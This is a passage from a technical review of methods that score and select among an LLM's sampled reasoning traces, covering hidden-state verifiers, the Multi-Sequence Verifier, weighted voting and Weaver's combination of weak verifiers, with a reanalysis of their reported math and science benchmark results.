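$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[y\ln(p_t^r+p_t^b)+(1-y)\ln(p_t^w+p_t^b)\big].$$

A model that put all its probability on the buffer would have zero loss on every trace, so minimizing this loss does not require $p^r$ to match a frequency. The scores can still rank traces well. In the researchers' tests, the version with a buffer selected traces better than an ordinary two-class version.

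On six competition sets totaling 260 problems, TrajSelector chose a correct answer from 32 traces for 137 problems, compared with 124 for majority voting. Averaged over the sets, accuracy was 58.8% for TrajSelector, 54.2% for majority voting, and 54.5% for the best of seven larger reward models. With 64 traces, TrajSelector's lead over majority voting shrank to six problems. The paper also reports an average of 67.9% with a 14-billion-parameter generator, but the average calculated from its counts for the six sets is 62.3%, about two points above majority voting.

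*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses a still smaller network, with about 2 million parameters, trained with the same kind of pairwise loss that Montgomery and colleagues used. Its scores therefore rank traces but are not probabilities. In best-of-8 tests with four Qwen3 generators on four mathematics sets, it matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-based verifier in 15 of 16 cases. A 7-billion-parameter process verifier did better than the small network on the three harder sets. When Li and Zhu gave their network text instead of hidden states, its AUC within problems was 0.519, barely above chance.

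### Scoring each answer in view of the others

TrajSelector and HSRM score each trace separately. Majority voting compares traces, but only by their final answers. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) combine evidence from within each trace with comparison across traces. Their Multi-Sequence Verifier (MSV) is a single transformer layer that uses the hidden states of all the answers to estimate the probability that each one is right.

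When a trace ends, the system prompts the generator to state its final answer and collects the final-layer hidden states of up to 40 answer tokens. These vectors already carry information from the preceding reasoning. The verifier generalised worse when Kim and colleagues also let it attend to the reasoning tokens. They add a learned vector to mark which trace each token came from, then join all the answers into one sequence.

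In a transformer layer, *attention* updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors, and a *mask* limits which tokens can contribute. MSV uses four masks. The last column shows which traces could contribute to the answer of trace 5 in the earlier example, where traces 5 to 7 answered 42.

| Mask | Which tokens can contribute | For trace 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All answers | Traces 1 to 8 |
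| Equivalence | Answers that are mathematically equal | Traces 5 to 7 |
| Within-sequence | All answers from the same trace | Trace 5 |
| Within-answer | This answer only | Trace 5 |

The last two masks differ only when a trace supplies several intermediate answers. The layer computes attention under every mask and mixes the results with learned weights. In an early-stopping version with 16 traces on AIME, removing the full mask raised the Brier score only from 0.038 to 0.040, while removing any other single mask raised it to between 0.045 and 0.050.

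MSV also receives the share of traces that agree with each answer, which in the example is 4/8 for 36, 3/8 for 42 and 1/8 for 40. A small network converts each share into a vector and adds it to the hidden state of the answer's last token. This lets the verifier learn from labelled problems how much weight to give an answer's share of the vote, whereas majority voting fixes this in advance.

A linear layer then turns each answer's vector into a logit $z$. Equal answers must be equally correct, so MSV averages their logits. If $C(n)$ is the set of traces whose answer equals that of trace $n$, the final score is

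$$\tilde y_n=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{|C(n)|}\sum_{m\in C(n)}z_m\Big).$$

Averaging the scores of identical answers in the eight-trace example would give 0.23 for 36, 0.71 for 42 and 0.90 for 40, so best-of-N would still return 40. Averaging does not reward frequent answers. If the lone answer deserves a lower score, the attention layer or the agreement feature has to lower it. *TRACE* (2026), a verifier for search agents, also passes evidence between traces but lets identical answers keep different scores, because each answer depends on its own search.

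The training loss is binary cross-entropy, $-[y\ln\tilde y+(1-y)\ln(1-\tilde y)]$, summed over the answers. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the expected loss is lowest at a score of 0.7, so training rewards calibrated scores. Kim and colleagues trained on 64 traces for each of 224 problems. Doubling the number of problems did not improve a simple probe, so they did not add more.

### Tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator

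Kim and colleagues generated the traces with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tested on 448 problems from each of four mathematics sets and 134 from AMC12, another American school competition. The training problems came from a collection whose makers had removed problems that appear in the test sets. Each trace could have at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so the verifiers may have partly learned to recognise unfinished attempts.

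On AIME, the Brier score fell from 0.086 with the probe to 0.039 with MSV on 64 traces. The next table gives the accuracy of the selected answers. MSV-1 has the same architecture as MSV but processes one trace at a time, and the reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Selector, 64 traces | MATH | OlympiadBench | AMC12 | AIME | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 |
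| Probe | 74.3 | 51.1 | 52.7 | 49.0 | 33.4 |
| Probe, weighted vote | 75.0 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 32.1 |
| 7B reward model | 73.9 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 33.9 |
| 7B reward model, weighted vote | 73.4 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 29.7 |
| MSV-1 | 72.5 | 46.3 | 51.6 | 46.2 | 31.8 |
| MSV-64 | 76.1 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 51.0 | 35.4 |

MSV-64 leads on all five sets. The abstract's "up to 6%" is the relative gain on AMC12, from 55.2% to 58.7%, a difference of four or five problems. On the other sets, MSV-64 leads the best alternative by one to two points. The gain comes from access to the other traces rather than from the larger architecture, since MSV-1 does worse than the simple probe on every set.

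That access did not help with few traces. At four traces per problem, the probe with a weighted vote was slightly ahead of MSV on every set. At 16, MSV led on four sets, though by only 0.2 points on MATH and 0.3 on OlympiadBench. The reward model led on Omni-MATH.

The gain also depends on recognising equivalent answers, which Kim and colleagues normally do with SymPy, a symbolic algebra program. When they retrained MSV without logit averaging and replaced SymPy with a random decision, accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 34.8% to 33.6%. That removed most of MSV's advantage, because the simple probe achieves about the same accuracy without comparing traces, though they describe the result as remarkably stable. The standard version, trained with SymPy but run with the random checker, fell from 35.6% to 25.1%.

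MSV-64 was also the best selector with three other generators. It led the best single-trace method by 1.3 points on AIME with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by 0.7 points on AIME with Qwen3-1.7B, and by 4.0 points on MATH with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model not trained to reason at length.

### Why the selections improved

Kim and colleagues attribute the better selections to better calibration, but calibration can't be the direct cause. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibration that preserves this order never changes which trace is selected. MSV must therefore have ranked the traces better for some problems.

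The Brier score does not separate these effects. If $s_k$ is a score, $f_k$ the share of traces that receive it, $a_k$ the share of those traces that are right, and $\bar a$ the overall share of right traces, then

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k f_k(s_k-a_k)^2-\sum_k f_k(a_k-\bar a)^2+\bar a(1-\bar a).$$

The first sum measures miscalibration, and recalibration can reduce it to zero. The second measures discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate traces with a high chance of being right from those with a low chance. The last term does not depend on the verifier and is 0.20 on AIME.

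The probe's calibration error on AIME was 0.10. If the gap between score and accuracy were that size at every score, it would add 0.01 to the Brier score, so perfect recalibration would only lower the Brier score from 0.086 to 0.076. Recalibration would help somewhat more if the gaps were uneven, but most of the drop to 0.039 probably came from better discrimination.

Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. With 16 traces on MATH, MSV had a higher calibration error than the probe (0.113 against 0.073) but selected a correct answer more often (74.7% against 73.5%). With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME, the two had almost equal calibration errors, but MSV had a higher AUC (0.986 against 0.953) and selected a correct answer slightly more often.

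However, part of this discrimination may only reflect differences in difficulty between problems, which don't help a verifier choose among answers to the same problem. When 64 answers disagree widely, the problem is probably hard, and a verifier that sees them all can lower all their scores. This may explain why the Brier score on AIME fell by more than half while accuracy rose by only two points over the probe. Computing AUC within each problem would show whether this is the case, but Kim and colleagues report only pooled figures.

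### Why weighted votes fail

Rescaling spoiled a weighted vote in the eight-trace example, but it can also correct one. Suppose three wrong traces give the same answer and score 0.3 each, while the only right trace scores 0.8. Best-of-N returns the right answer, but a weighted vote returns the wrong one, by 0.9 to 0.8. If recalibration moves the scores to 0.2 and 0.85, their order stays the same, but the right answer now wins the vote by 0.85 to 0.6.

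CISC with P(True) also needed rescaled scores to save 46% of traces. It saved only 32% when Taubenfeld and colleagues used the raw scores, without a temperature chosen on held-out questions.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, weighted voting made the 7-billion-parameter reward model less accurate on all five sets, including by eight points on AIME. On one Omni-MATH problem, the probe gave its highest score to the only right trace among 16, but the other traces outvoted it in the weighted vote. Montgomery and colleagues' verifier gained from voting, probably because their generator's majority answers were already good. On AIME, the majority answers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model were 13 points less accurate than the probe's choices.

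A raw weighted vote has a more basic flaw. A score of 0.3 means that a trace is probably wrong, yet it still adds to the total for the trace's answer. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived what the weight should be. Let $q$ be the chance that the generator answers this question correctly and $m$ the number of different answers among the traces. Assume that traces are independent once the right answer is fixed, and that all wrong answers are equally likely. The most probable answer is then the one with the largest sum of

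$$w=\ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{right})}{P(s\mid\text{wrong})}+\ln\frac{q(m-1)}{1-q}$$

over its traces. The first term is the evidence from the verifier's score $s$, and the second is the evidence from the vote itself. If the scores are calibrated for this question, Bayes' rule makes the first term $\text{logit}(s)-\text{logit}(q)$, and the weight simplifies to

$$w=\text{logit}(s)+\ln(m-1).$$

With two candidate answers, the second term is zero. Each wrong trace in the example has a weight of −0.85, for a total of −2.54, and the right trace has a weight of 1.39. The right answer wins without rescaling, because repeating an answer with negative weights now lowers its total. The independence assumption is doubtful, though, since traces from one generator often share a mistake.

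In practice, Kuang and colleagues weight each vote by $\text{logit}(s)-\text{logit}(b)$, where $s$ is the trace's score, so a trace that scores below $b$ counts against its answer. They choose $b$ on held-out questions to maximise the vote's accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over five generators on MATH training problems, with 32 traces.

| Process verifier | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Raw weighted vote | Logit-weighted vote |
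|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 |

The new weights add 2.5 and 3.2 points to the raw weighted vote with two of the three selectors in the table, but hardly help with the weakest one. The best $b$ differs between generators, so a developer who changes the generator has to fit $b$ again.

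Qwen-PRM-7B is the reward model that Kim and colleagues used as a baseline. A raw weighted vote also lowered its accuracy below best-of-N, but the logit-weighted vote raised it by 1.5 points. Kim and colleagues compared MSV only with raw weighted votes, so part of MSV's lead over voting may come from a poor choice of weights.

### Stopping early and abstaining

Rescaling scores can change which ones pass a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues used their probe to end a trace at the first intermediate answer that scored above 0.85. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, this saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% without lowering accuracy. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of intermediate answers was about five points less accurate than using the probe, with similar token use. A developer could not safely reuse these thresholds on AIME,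 where the MATH-trained probe's calibration error was 0.28.

Kim and colleagues extended early stopping to parallel traces. Whenever a trace produces the word "Wait", about every 200 tokens on AIME, the system prompts the generator for its current answer. MSV scores that answer using earlier answers from all traces. Once a score passes the threshold, the system stops all traces and returns that answer. This version omits logit averaging because poor early estimates would keep pulling down later ones. With 16 traces on AIME, including the averaging raised the Brier score from 0.038 to 0.047.

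On MATH, MSV with 64 traces matched the highest accuracy of the single-trace verifiers using less than half the tokens. It also had the best trade-off between accuracy and tokens on the other datasets except Omni-MATH. Scoring speed matters because the verifier must score every intermediate answer. On AIME without early stopping, generating the reasoning for 64 traces took 132 seconds. Scoring added 23 seconds with MSV and 119 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter reward model.

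These comparisons don't show a benefit from calibration either. Kim and colleagues drew each trade-off curve by trying every threshold from 0 to 1, so rescaling all the scores without changing their order would leave the curve the same and change only the threshold for each point. A better ordering of answers across problems and over time improves the curve. Recognising a hard problem helps here, unlike in best-of-N, because it keeps the system from stopping on a doubtful answer. Calibration helps with choosing the threshold in advance.

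*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) uses hidden-state scores to drop weak traces while the others continue. Like best-of-N, a rule that always drops a problem's lowest-scoring traces needs only the ranking of their scores.

To decide when to abstain, a system needs accurate probabilities from its verifier. If a wrong answer loses four points and a right one earns one, the system should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%. If the verifier gives 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time, the system will answer and lose points on average. *Critique to Verify* (2025) has a verifier write several critiques of each solution and scores the solution by the share that judge it correct. It uses this score both to weight votes and to decide when to abstain, although voting can tolerate errors of scale that would make abstention unreliable. For the answers that MSV-64 selected,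 the calibration error was 0.07 on AIME but 0.17 on AMC12, where the small number of problems makes the estimate noisy.

A verifier can also help decide whether to generate more traces. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to write out a comparison of two solutions and rate each from 0 to 10. The system generates another solution only if the verifier judges both wrong, which a ranking of the two could not show. With solutions from Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, it reached 77% accuracy using 75% of the tokens that a majority vote needed.

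The ratings differ slightly from probabilities because Garg and colleagues, to keep training stable, convert a rating $v$ to $0.1+0.08v$ before computing a cross-entropy reward. If a solution has a 70% chance of being right, a rating of 7.5 therefore earns the highest expected reward. A developer who read that rating as 75% would stop sampling slightly too soon.

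## Weaver, a combination of weak verifiers that needs few labels

A developer who lacks the labelled traces needed to train the Multi-Sequence Verifier can still download dozens of ready-made verifiers, but it is hard to know which to trust on a new task. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a system called Weaver. It estimates each verifier's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, and needs the right answers to only a few questions.

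The verifier pool contains 33 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some are reward models, which give each response a numerical score, and the others are chat models prompted to judge whether a response is correct. Selection accuracy differed by up to 37.5 points between individual verifiers, so a plain average gives some very poor verifiers as much weight as the best ones.

Combining different verifiers helps more than scoring repeatedly with one. On GPQA, the best reward model selected a correct answer for 58.4% of questions. Scoring every response five times with that model, using a different prompt each time, lowered this to 55.3%, while combining the five most accurate reward models raised it to 64.1%.

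### From scores to votes

The raw scores are not comparable, since one reward model might use a range of −20 to 15 and another a range of 0 to 1. Weaver first rescales each verifier's scores:

$$s'=\frac{s-\min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}.$$

It then converts each score to a vote, 1 for accept or 0 for reject, using a threshold tuned on the few labelled questions. This loses information, since scores of 0.71 and 0.99 may become the same vote. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the verifiers' outputs, using votes instead of scores lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 93.1% on MATH-500 and from 78.1% to 74.3% on GPQA. Weaver converts the scores anyway because its estimation method works on binary votes.

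Finally, Weaver drops verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing. If between 20% and 80% of traces are correct, it keeps only verifiers whose acceptance rate is also in that range. If more than 80% are correct, it drops only verifiers that accept fewer than 20% of traces, and if fewer than 20% are correct, it drops only those that accept more than 80%. Dropping both kinds of extreme verifier raised accuracy from 52.0% to 72.7% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, but only from 90.4% to 90.8% on MATH-500.

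### The hidden variable and the posterior

Weaver uses statistical methods from *weak supervision*, a family of methods that label data by combining unreliable sources, such as crowd workers or hand-written rules. Weaver treats the correctness of a trace as a hidden variable $Y$, which is 1 if the trace is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $\pi$ is the share of correct traces. Verifier $k$ has a true positive rate $t_k$ and a false positive rate $f_k$.

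The model assumes that votes are independent once $Y$ is fixed. Among wrong traces, for example, one verifier's mistaken acceptance must not make another's more likely. Without this assumption, describing how 33 verifiers vote on correct traces would take $2^{33}-1$ numbers, or about 8.6 billion. With it, 33 are enough. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a trace with votes $s_1,\dots,s_m$ is correct:

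$$P(Y=1\mid s_1,\dots,s_m)=\frac{\pi\prod_k P(s_k\mid Y=1)}{\pi\prod_k P(s_k\mid Y=1)+(1-\pi)\prod_k P(s_k\mid Y=0)}.$$

Weaver selects the trace with the highest value. As before, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a trace is correct by $t_k/f_k$, and a rejection multiplies them by $(1-t_k)/(1-f_k)$. Here is an example with three verifiers:

| Verifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | Factor if it accepts | Factor if it rejects |
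|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose 40% of traces are correct, so the odds before any vote are 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. If A accepts a trace while B and C reject it, the odds become 0.667 × 4.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, a probability of 0.55. If A rejects a trace that B and C accept, the odds become 0.667 × 0.125 × 1.75 × 1.2 = 0.175, a probability of 0.15. A plain average of the votes would favor the trace with two acceptances, but Weaver selects the one that only A accepted.

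### Estimating error rates from agreement

To use this formula, Weaver needs each verifier's error rates, which would normally require labelled traces. It gets them from patterns of agreement. Let $d_k=t_k-f_k$, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one. If votes are independent once $Y$ is fixed, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only because both respond to $Y$, and the covariance of their votes is

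$$\text{Cov}(S_i,S_j)=\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i d_j.$$

Three verifiers give three such equations, which together determine each $d$ up to its sign:

$$d_A^2=\frac{\text{Cov}(S_A,S_B)\,\text{Cov}(S_A,S_C)}{\pi(1-\pi)\,\text{Cov}(S_B,S_C)}.$$

In the example, A accepts 48% of all traces and B accepts 52%. By chance they would both accept about 25%, but they both accept 30%, which gives a covariance of 0.0504. The covariance is 0.0168 for A and C and 0.0072 for B and C. The formula then gives $d_A=0.7$, so A's true positive rate is 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.9 and its false positive rate is 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.2, as in the table. Only $\pi$ had to come from labelled data. With 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs, which give far more equations than unknowns, and Weaver uses gradient descent to find the rates that best fit all of them.

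The covariances don't determine the sign of the result. If every $d$ in the example were negative, A would accept 6% of correct traces and 76% of wrong ones, but the three verifiers would agree just as often. The method therefore has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues made this assumption more likely to hold by excluding reward models that ranked responses no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets. That check used labelled data beyond the few labelled questions that Weaver itself needs.

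Errors that verifiers share also distort the estimates. Suppose B and C have a correlation of about 0.1 both among correct traces and among wrong ones, which raises their covariance from 0.0072 to 0.0288. The estimate of $d_A$ falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and that of $d_B$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so Weaver would now select the trace that B and C accepted. One such pair matters less among 33 verifiers, but the assumption fails in the real data. *FUSE* (2026), which presents a method for combining verifiers without labels, reports that the verifiers in Weaver's released data are correlated even among traces with the same correctness.

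### Results with a 70-billion-parameter generator

Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generated 100 traces per question. MMLU College consists of college-level science, mathematics and medicine questions from MMLU, and MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU. RewardBench is a public leaderboard of reward models.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
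| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Average of RewardBench's top ten | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver beats the majority vote by 15.5 points on average and recovers 78% of the headroom. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the generator and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, it averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for the majority vote. Coverage was 97.4%, so Weaver recovered only 32% of the headroom with these smaller verifiers.

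The 18.6-point lead over plain averaging overstates what the weights contribute, because the average in the table covers only ten reward models and no judges. In their distillation experiments, Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report a plain average that apparently covers the whole pool. It scores 92.4% on MATH-500, 66.2% on GPQA Diamond, 95.1% on MMLU College and 87.4% on MMLU Pro. Its mean is 85.3%, compared with 87.9% for Weaver in the same experiments. If that average uses all 33 verifiers, most of the gain over the majority vote comes from the size and variety of the pool. The weights then add about 7 points on GPQA Diamond, 3 on MMLU Pro, 1 on MATH-500 and nothing on MMLU College.

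### How many labels a supervised combination needs

A developer with some labelled questions could learn the weights directly. Logistic regression gives each verifier a weight and converts the weighted sum of scores into a probability. Naive Bayes uses the same kind of posterior as Weaver, but estimates each verifier's behaviour from labelled traces. The table compares both methods with Weaver when each has labels for 1% of the questions (five questions each on MATH-500 and MMLU Pro). The last row shows Weaver with labels for 5%.

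| Method | Labelled questions | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1% | 67.4 | 47.2 | 60.2 |
| Logistic regression | 1% | 70.5 | 55.9 | 72.1 |
| Weaver | 1% | 90.4 | 67.1 | 87.0 |
| Weaver | 5% | 92.4 | 72.7 | 90.4 |

With so few labels, both supervised methods do worse on MATH-500 than taking a single trace. The 500 labelled traces come from only five questions, so weights fitted to them may not suit other questions.

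With labels for 20% of GPQA Diamond, logistic regression reached 69.8% and naive Bayes 57.6%. Logistic regression scored higher than Weaver did with 1% of the labels, but lower than Weaver did with 5%. Labels beyond 5% did not improve Weaver, so logistic regression needs more than four times as many labelled questions to match Weaver's best result. Naive Bayes was 15 points below that result.

Logistic regression scores higher than Weaver when labels are plentiful. It reaches 97.2% on MATH-500, compared with Weaver's 93.4%, and 92.0% on MMLU Pro, which is equal to the coverage there. But the regression was probably fitted to the same traces it was tested on, as the paper's other "oracle" combinations were, so these figures don't show how it would do on new questions.

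Labels could also be used to pick the single best verifier. On MATH-500, the best reward model alone selected a correct answer for 94.4% of questions, slightly more than Weaver did. But a small labelled set does not reliably identify that model. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) tested this approach and logistic regression on tasks such as arranging a living room, with five random labelled sets of each size up to 50 examples. On several tasks, the results of both still depended strongly on which examples were labelled, and logistic regression with 50 labels did not beat Weaver.

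Weaver's results may depend on more labels than the stated 1%. On MATH-500, where 78% of traces are correct, the filtering rule described above should drop both verifiers that accept almost everything and those that reject almost everything. That filter scored 90.8% in the comparison of filters, but the reported 93.4% matches a variant that drops only verifiers that reject almost everything. On GPQA Diamond, that variant scored 60.6% and the stated rule scored 72.7%. If the researchers chose the filter separately for each benchmark, they needed labels to choose it, and a developer without labels would not know which filter to use.

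### A 400-million-parameter copy

Running 33 verifiers on 100 traces takes 3,300 evaluations per question. To avoid this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a language model with 396 million parameters to predict Weaver's posterior from the question and the response. They trained it on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest.

| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
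|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | 93.4 | 73.2 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| Small model, trained on 80% of questions | 91.4 | 71.8 | 93.1 | 87.8 |
| Small model, trained on 20% of questions | 83.9 | 52.7 | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Small model, trained on 5% of questions | 78.4 | 42.6 | 83.5 | 69.2 |

The small model keeps about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with the largest training set, but is about as accurate as taking a single trace with the smallest. Training it needs no human labels beyond those Weaver already uses. However, a developer must first run the full pool of verifiers on many questions of the same kind, so the small model saves compute only on later questions.

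The paper reports that Weaver uses $35.35\times10^{18}$ operations per question and the small model uses $1.01\times10^{18}$. That is a reduction of 97%, though the paper states 99.97%. The difference may arise because the totals include generating the traces. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that the small model adds only 0.57% to the compute used for generation, which would make the reduction in verification compute alone about 99.98%.

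### The released scores on GPQA

Saad-Falcon and colleagues released their traces, verdicts and Weaver scores, and Iyengar tested how well the scores work for selecting traces. On MATH-500, choosing the trace with the highest Weaver score gave 86% accuracy with 4 traces and 93% with 64, compared with roughly 81% when selecting with the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, choosing by Weaver score gave only about 43%, while a single call to a randomly chosen judge, followed by a random pick among the accepted traces, gave 46% to 49%.

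Random choice would also give an accuracy of about 43%, since 42.9% of the GPQA traces are correct. The Weaver score in that release therefore appears to carry almost no information about which trace to choose for a GPQA question. Iyengar does not explain the result, and the explanations below are conjectures.

The number of traces is an unlikely cause. Weaver should reach about 54% with 4 traces and 66% with 64, according to the curve that Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted to their own GPQA Diamond results.

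The two results may be for different questions, since Iyengar used a set of 646 GPQA questions, the headline result is for GPQA Diamond, and the release contains both. But if the 646 include the 198 Diamond questions and Weaver answers 72% of those correctly, its accuracy on the other 448 would have to be about 30% to bring the overall figure down to 43%. That is far below the accuracy of choosing a trace at random, if those questions are about as hard. The headline figures may also not be for Diamond alone. The reported coverage of 81.0% matches 523 of 646 questions but no whole number of questions out of 198, and elsewhere the paper gives the same single-trace and majority-vote accuracies under the name "GPQA".

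A more plausible explanation is that the released GPQA scores come from a run with different settings. On GPQA Diamond, Weaver's accuracy was only 52.0% both without the filter and with a fixed threshold of 0.5. On MATH-500, it stayed at 88% or above in both cases. A wrong setting would therefore lower accuracy much more on GPQA, which matches the pattern Iyengar found, although 52% is still well above 43%.

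The sign ambiguity could also affect GPQA more than MATH-500. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct traces and 30% of wrong ones. On MATH-500, where 78% of traces are correct, the sign-reversed solution would give it a false positive rate of 1.24, which is impossible. On GPQA, the reversed solution would give it a true positive rate of 0.22 and a false positive rate of 0.82. Both are possible, so the voting patterns alone could not rule that solution out. But a complete reversal should select worse than chance, so a result of 43% would fit only a partial reversal, in which some verifiers got the wrong sign and cancelled out the rest. Refitting the model to the released verdicts and comparing its estimated error rates with the true ones would test this.

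Whatever the cause, a developer could have caught the failure with 50 labelled questions. At that sample size, an accuracy of 43% has a standard error of 7 points, so it would be hard to mistake for the expected 72%. Weaver reduces the number of labels needed to combine verifiers, but a developer still needs some to check that the combination works on a new task.

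## Formal geometry verifiers and held-out data

Held-out questions can expose a failure like Weaver's on GPQA, but a good result on them applies only to questions and traces like those in the sample. Users may bring harder problems, and a developer may replace the generator without retraining the verifier. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* tests both kinds of change.

### Labels, scores and fixed settings

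The problems come from FormalGeo7K, a collection of geometry problems with machine-readable descriptions. The generator, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, receives each problem with a plain-English list of the given facts, such as which points lie on a line. It writes 16 traces, each a derivation that ends in a number. A program labels a trace "Yes" if the number matches the answer key to within $10^{-6}$, and "No" otherwise.

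These labels ignore the derivation, which in geometry is usually faulty even when the answer is right. For each of 195 problems, the researchers picked a high-scoring trace with the correct answer. GPT-5.4 checked each derivation against the given facts, without being told whether the answer was correct. It labeled 12 derivations sound, 181 faulty and two uncertain. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. About 12% of the "faulty" verdicts concern details of the figure that the text leaves open, so the check may have been somewhat too strict. On GSM8K, by contrast, Brown and colleagues found the reasoning in traces with correct answers mostly sound.

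The verifier is another fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. It reads the problem, the given facts and one trace, and must reply "Yes" or "No". Its score $q$ is the probability that the reply starts with "Yes", normalised over these two words, so probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a score of 0.75. The researchers trained it for one epoch on 31,701 labelled traces from 3,338 problems, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

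A weighted vote selects the answer. Each trace has weight $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is its score after temperature scaling with $\tau$. Tuning on separate calibration problems gave $\tau=1.5$ and $\alpha=2$ for two seeds and $\tau=1.75$ and $\alpha=1$ for the third. With the first settings, a score of 0.9 becomes a weight of 0.66 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25, so one trace scored 0.9 outweighs two scored 0.5. It would not if the raw scores were used as weights.

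The researchers kept these settings for later tests with the same verifiers. If they had retuned the settings on each new problem set, the results would have overstated the performance a developer could expect on unlabeled problems.

### Harder problems

The new test set, HardShift441, contains 441 problems. A reference solver based on symbolic deduction failed on 406 of them, although it had solved all 184 problems in the older hard test set. The results in the next table were obtained with the same type of generator and the same verifiers for both sets.

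| | Older hard problems | HardShift441 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 16 traces | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Weighted vote, 16 traces | 56.5 | 38.0 |
| Coverage | 81.9 | 68.9 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 25% | 13% |

All the accuracies fall, as expected on harder problems, but the verifier also recovers only half as much of the headroom. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the share recovered fell more, from 23% to 7.5%.

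Many of the solvable problems that selection still misses have only one or two correct traces among the 16. When exactly one trace was correct, best-of-16 selected it 14.8% of the time and the weighted vote 4.9%, which is below the 6.3% expected from picking at random. When three or more were correct, the weighted vote was right 75.6% of the time and best-of-16 67.7%. Increasing the number of traces from 8 to 16 raised coverage by 8.6 points but raised the weighted vote's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

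In an earlier experiment, a verifier trained only on easy and medium problems raised accuracy on the older hard set by 3.3 points over majority voting. Adding hard problems to the training data increased the gain to 10.5 points. A 32-billion-parameter model used as the verifier without verifier training gained less than 5 points, so suitable labels helped more than a larger model for this task.

### Retraining on the new problems

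The obvious remedy is to label some of the new problems and retrain. The researchers split HardShift441 into 300 problems for training, 60 for calibration and 81 for development. Eight epochs of training made the verifier memorise the small training set, and over 80% of its scores on other problems were close to 0 or 1. Shorter training gave these results for the weighted vote:

| Verifier | 81 new problems | Change on older hard problems |
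|---|---|---|
| Original, not retrained | 39.5 | |
| Yes-or-no loss, one epoch | 35.8 | −4.4 |
| Ranking loss, two epochs | 44.4 | −9.2 |
| Ranking loss, 75% older labels | 44.4 | −3.8 |

The ranking loss compares traces of the same problem, like the pairwise losses described earlier. It improved results on the new problems but made them considerably worse on the older ones. Mixing three older labels with every new one kept the gain and reversed more than half of the decline, leaving a drop of about seven problems out of 184 on the older set. However, the gain is only four problems out of 81, and the researchers used the same 81 problems to compare many other interventions.

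They then tested whether the mixture works across model families. They collected 10,778 labels in the same 75/25 ratio, balanced across traces from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. They trained a verifier from each model and applied it to traces from all three. The last column shows the range over the three verifiers with the first training seed.

| Generator | One trace | Majority vote | Coverage | Weighted vote |
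|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9 | 46.9 | 80.2 | 49.4–59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.9 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 37.0–39.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.4 | 14.8 | 43.2 | 23.5–24.7 |

The verifiers were therefore useful for Llama's traces and hardly at all for Qwen2.5's, although the training data contained both.

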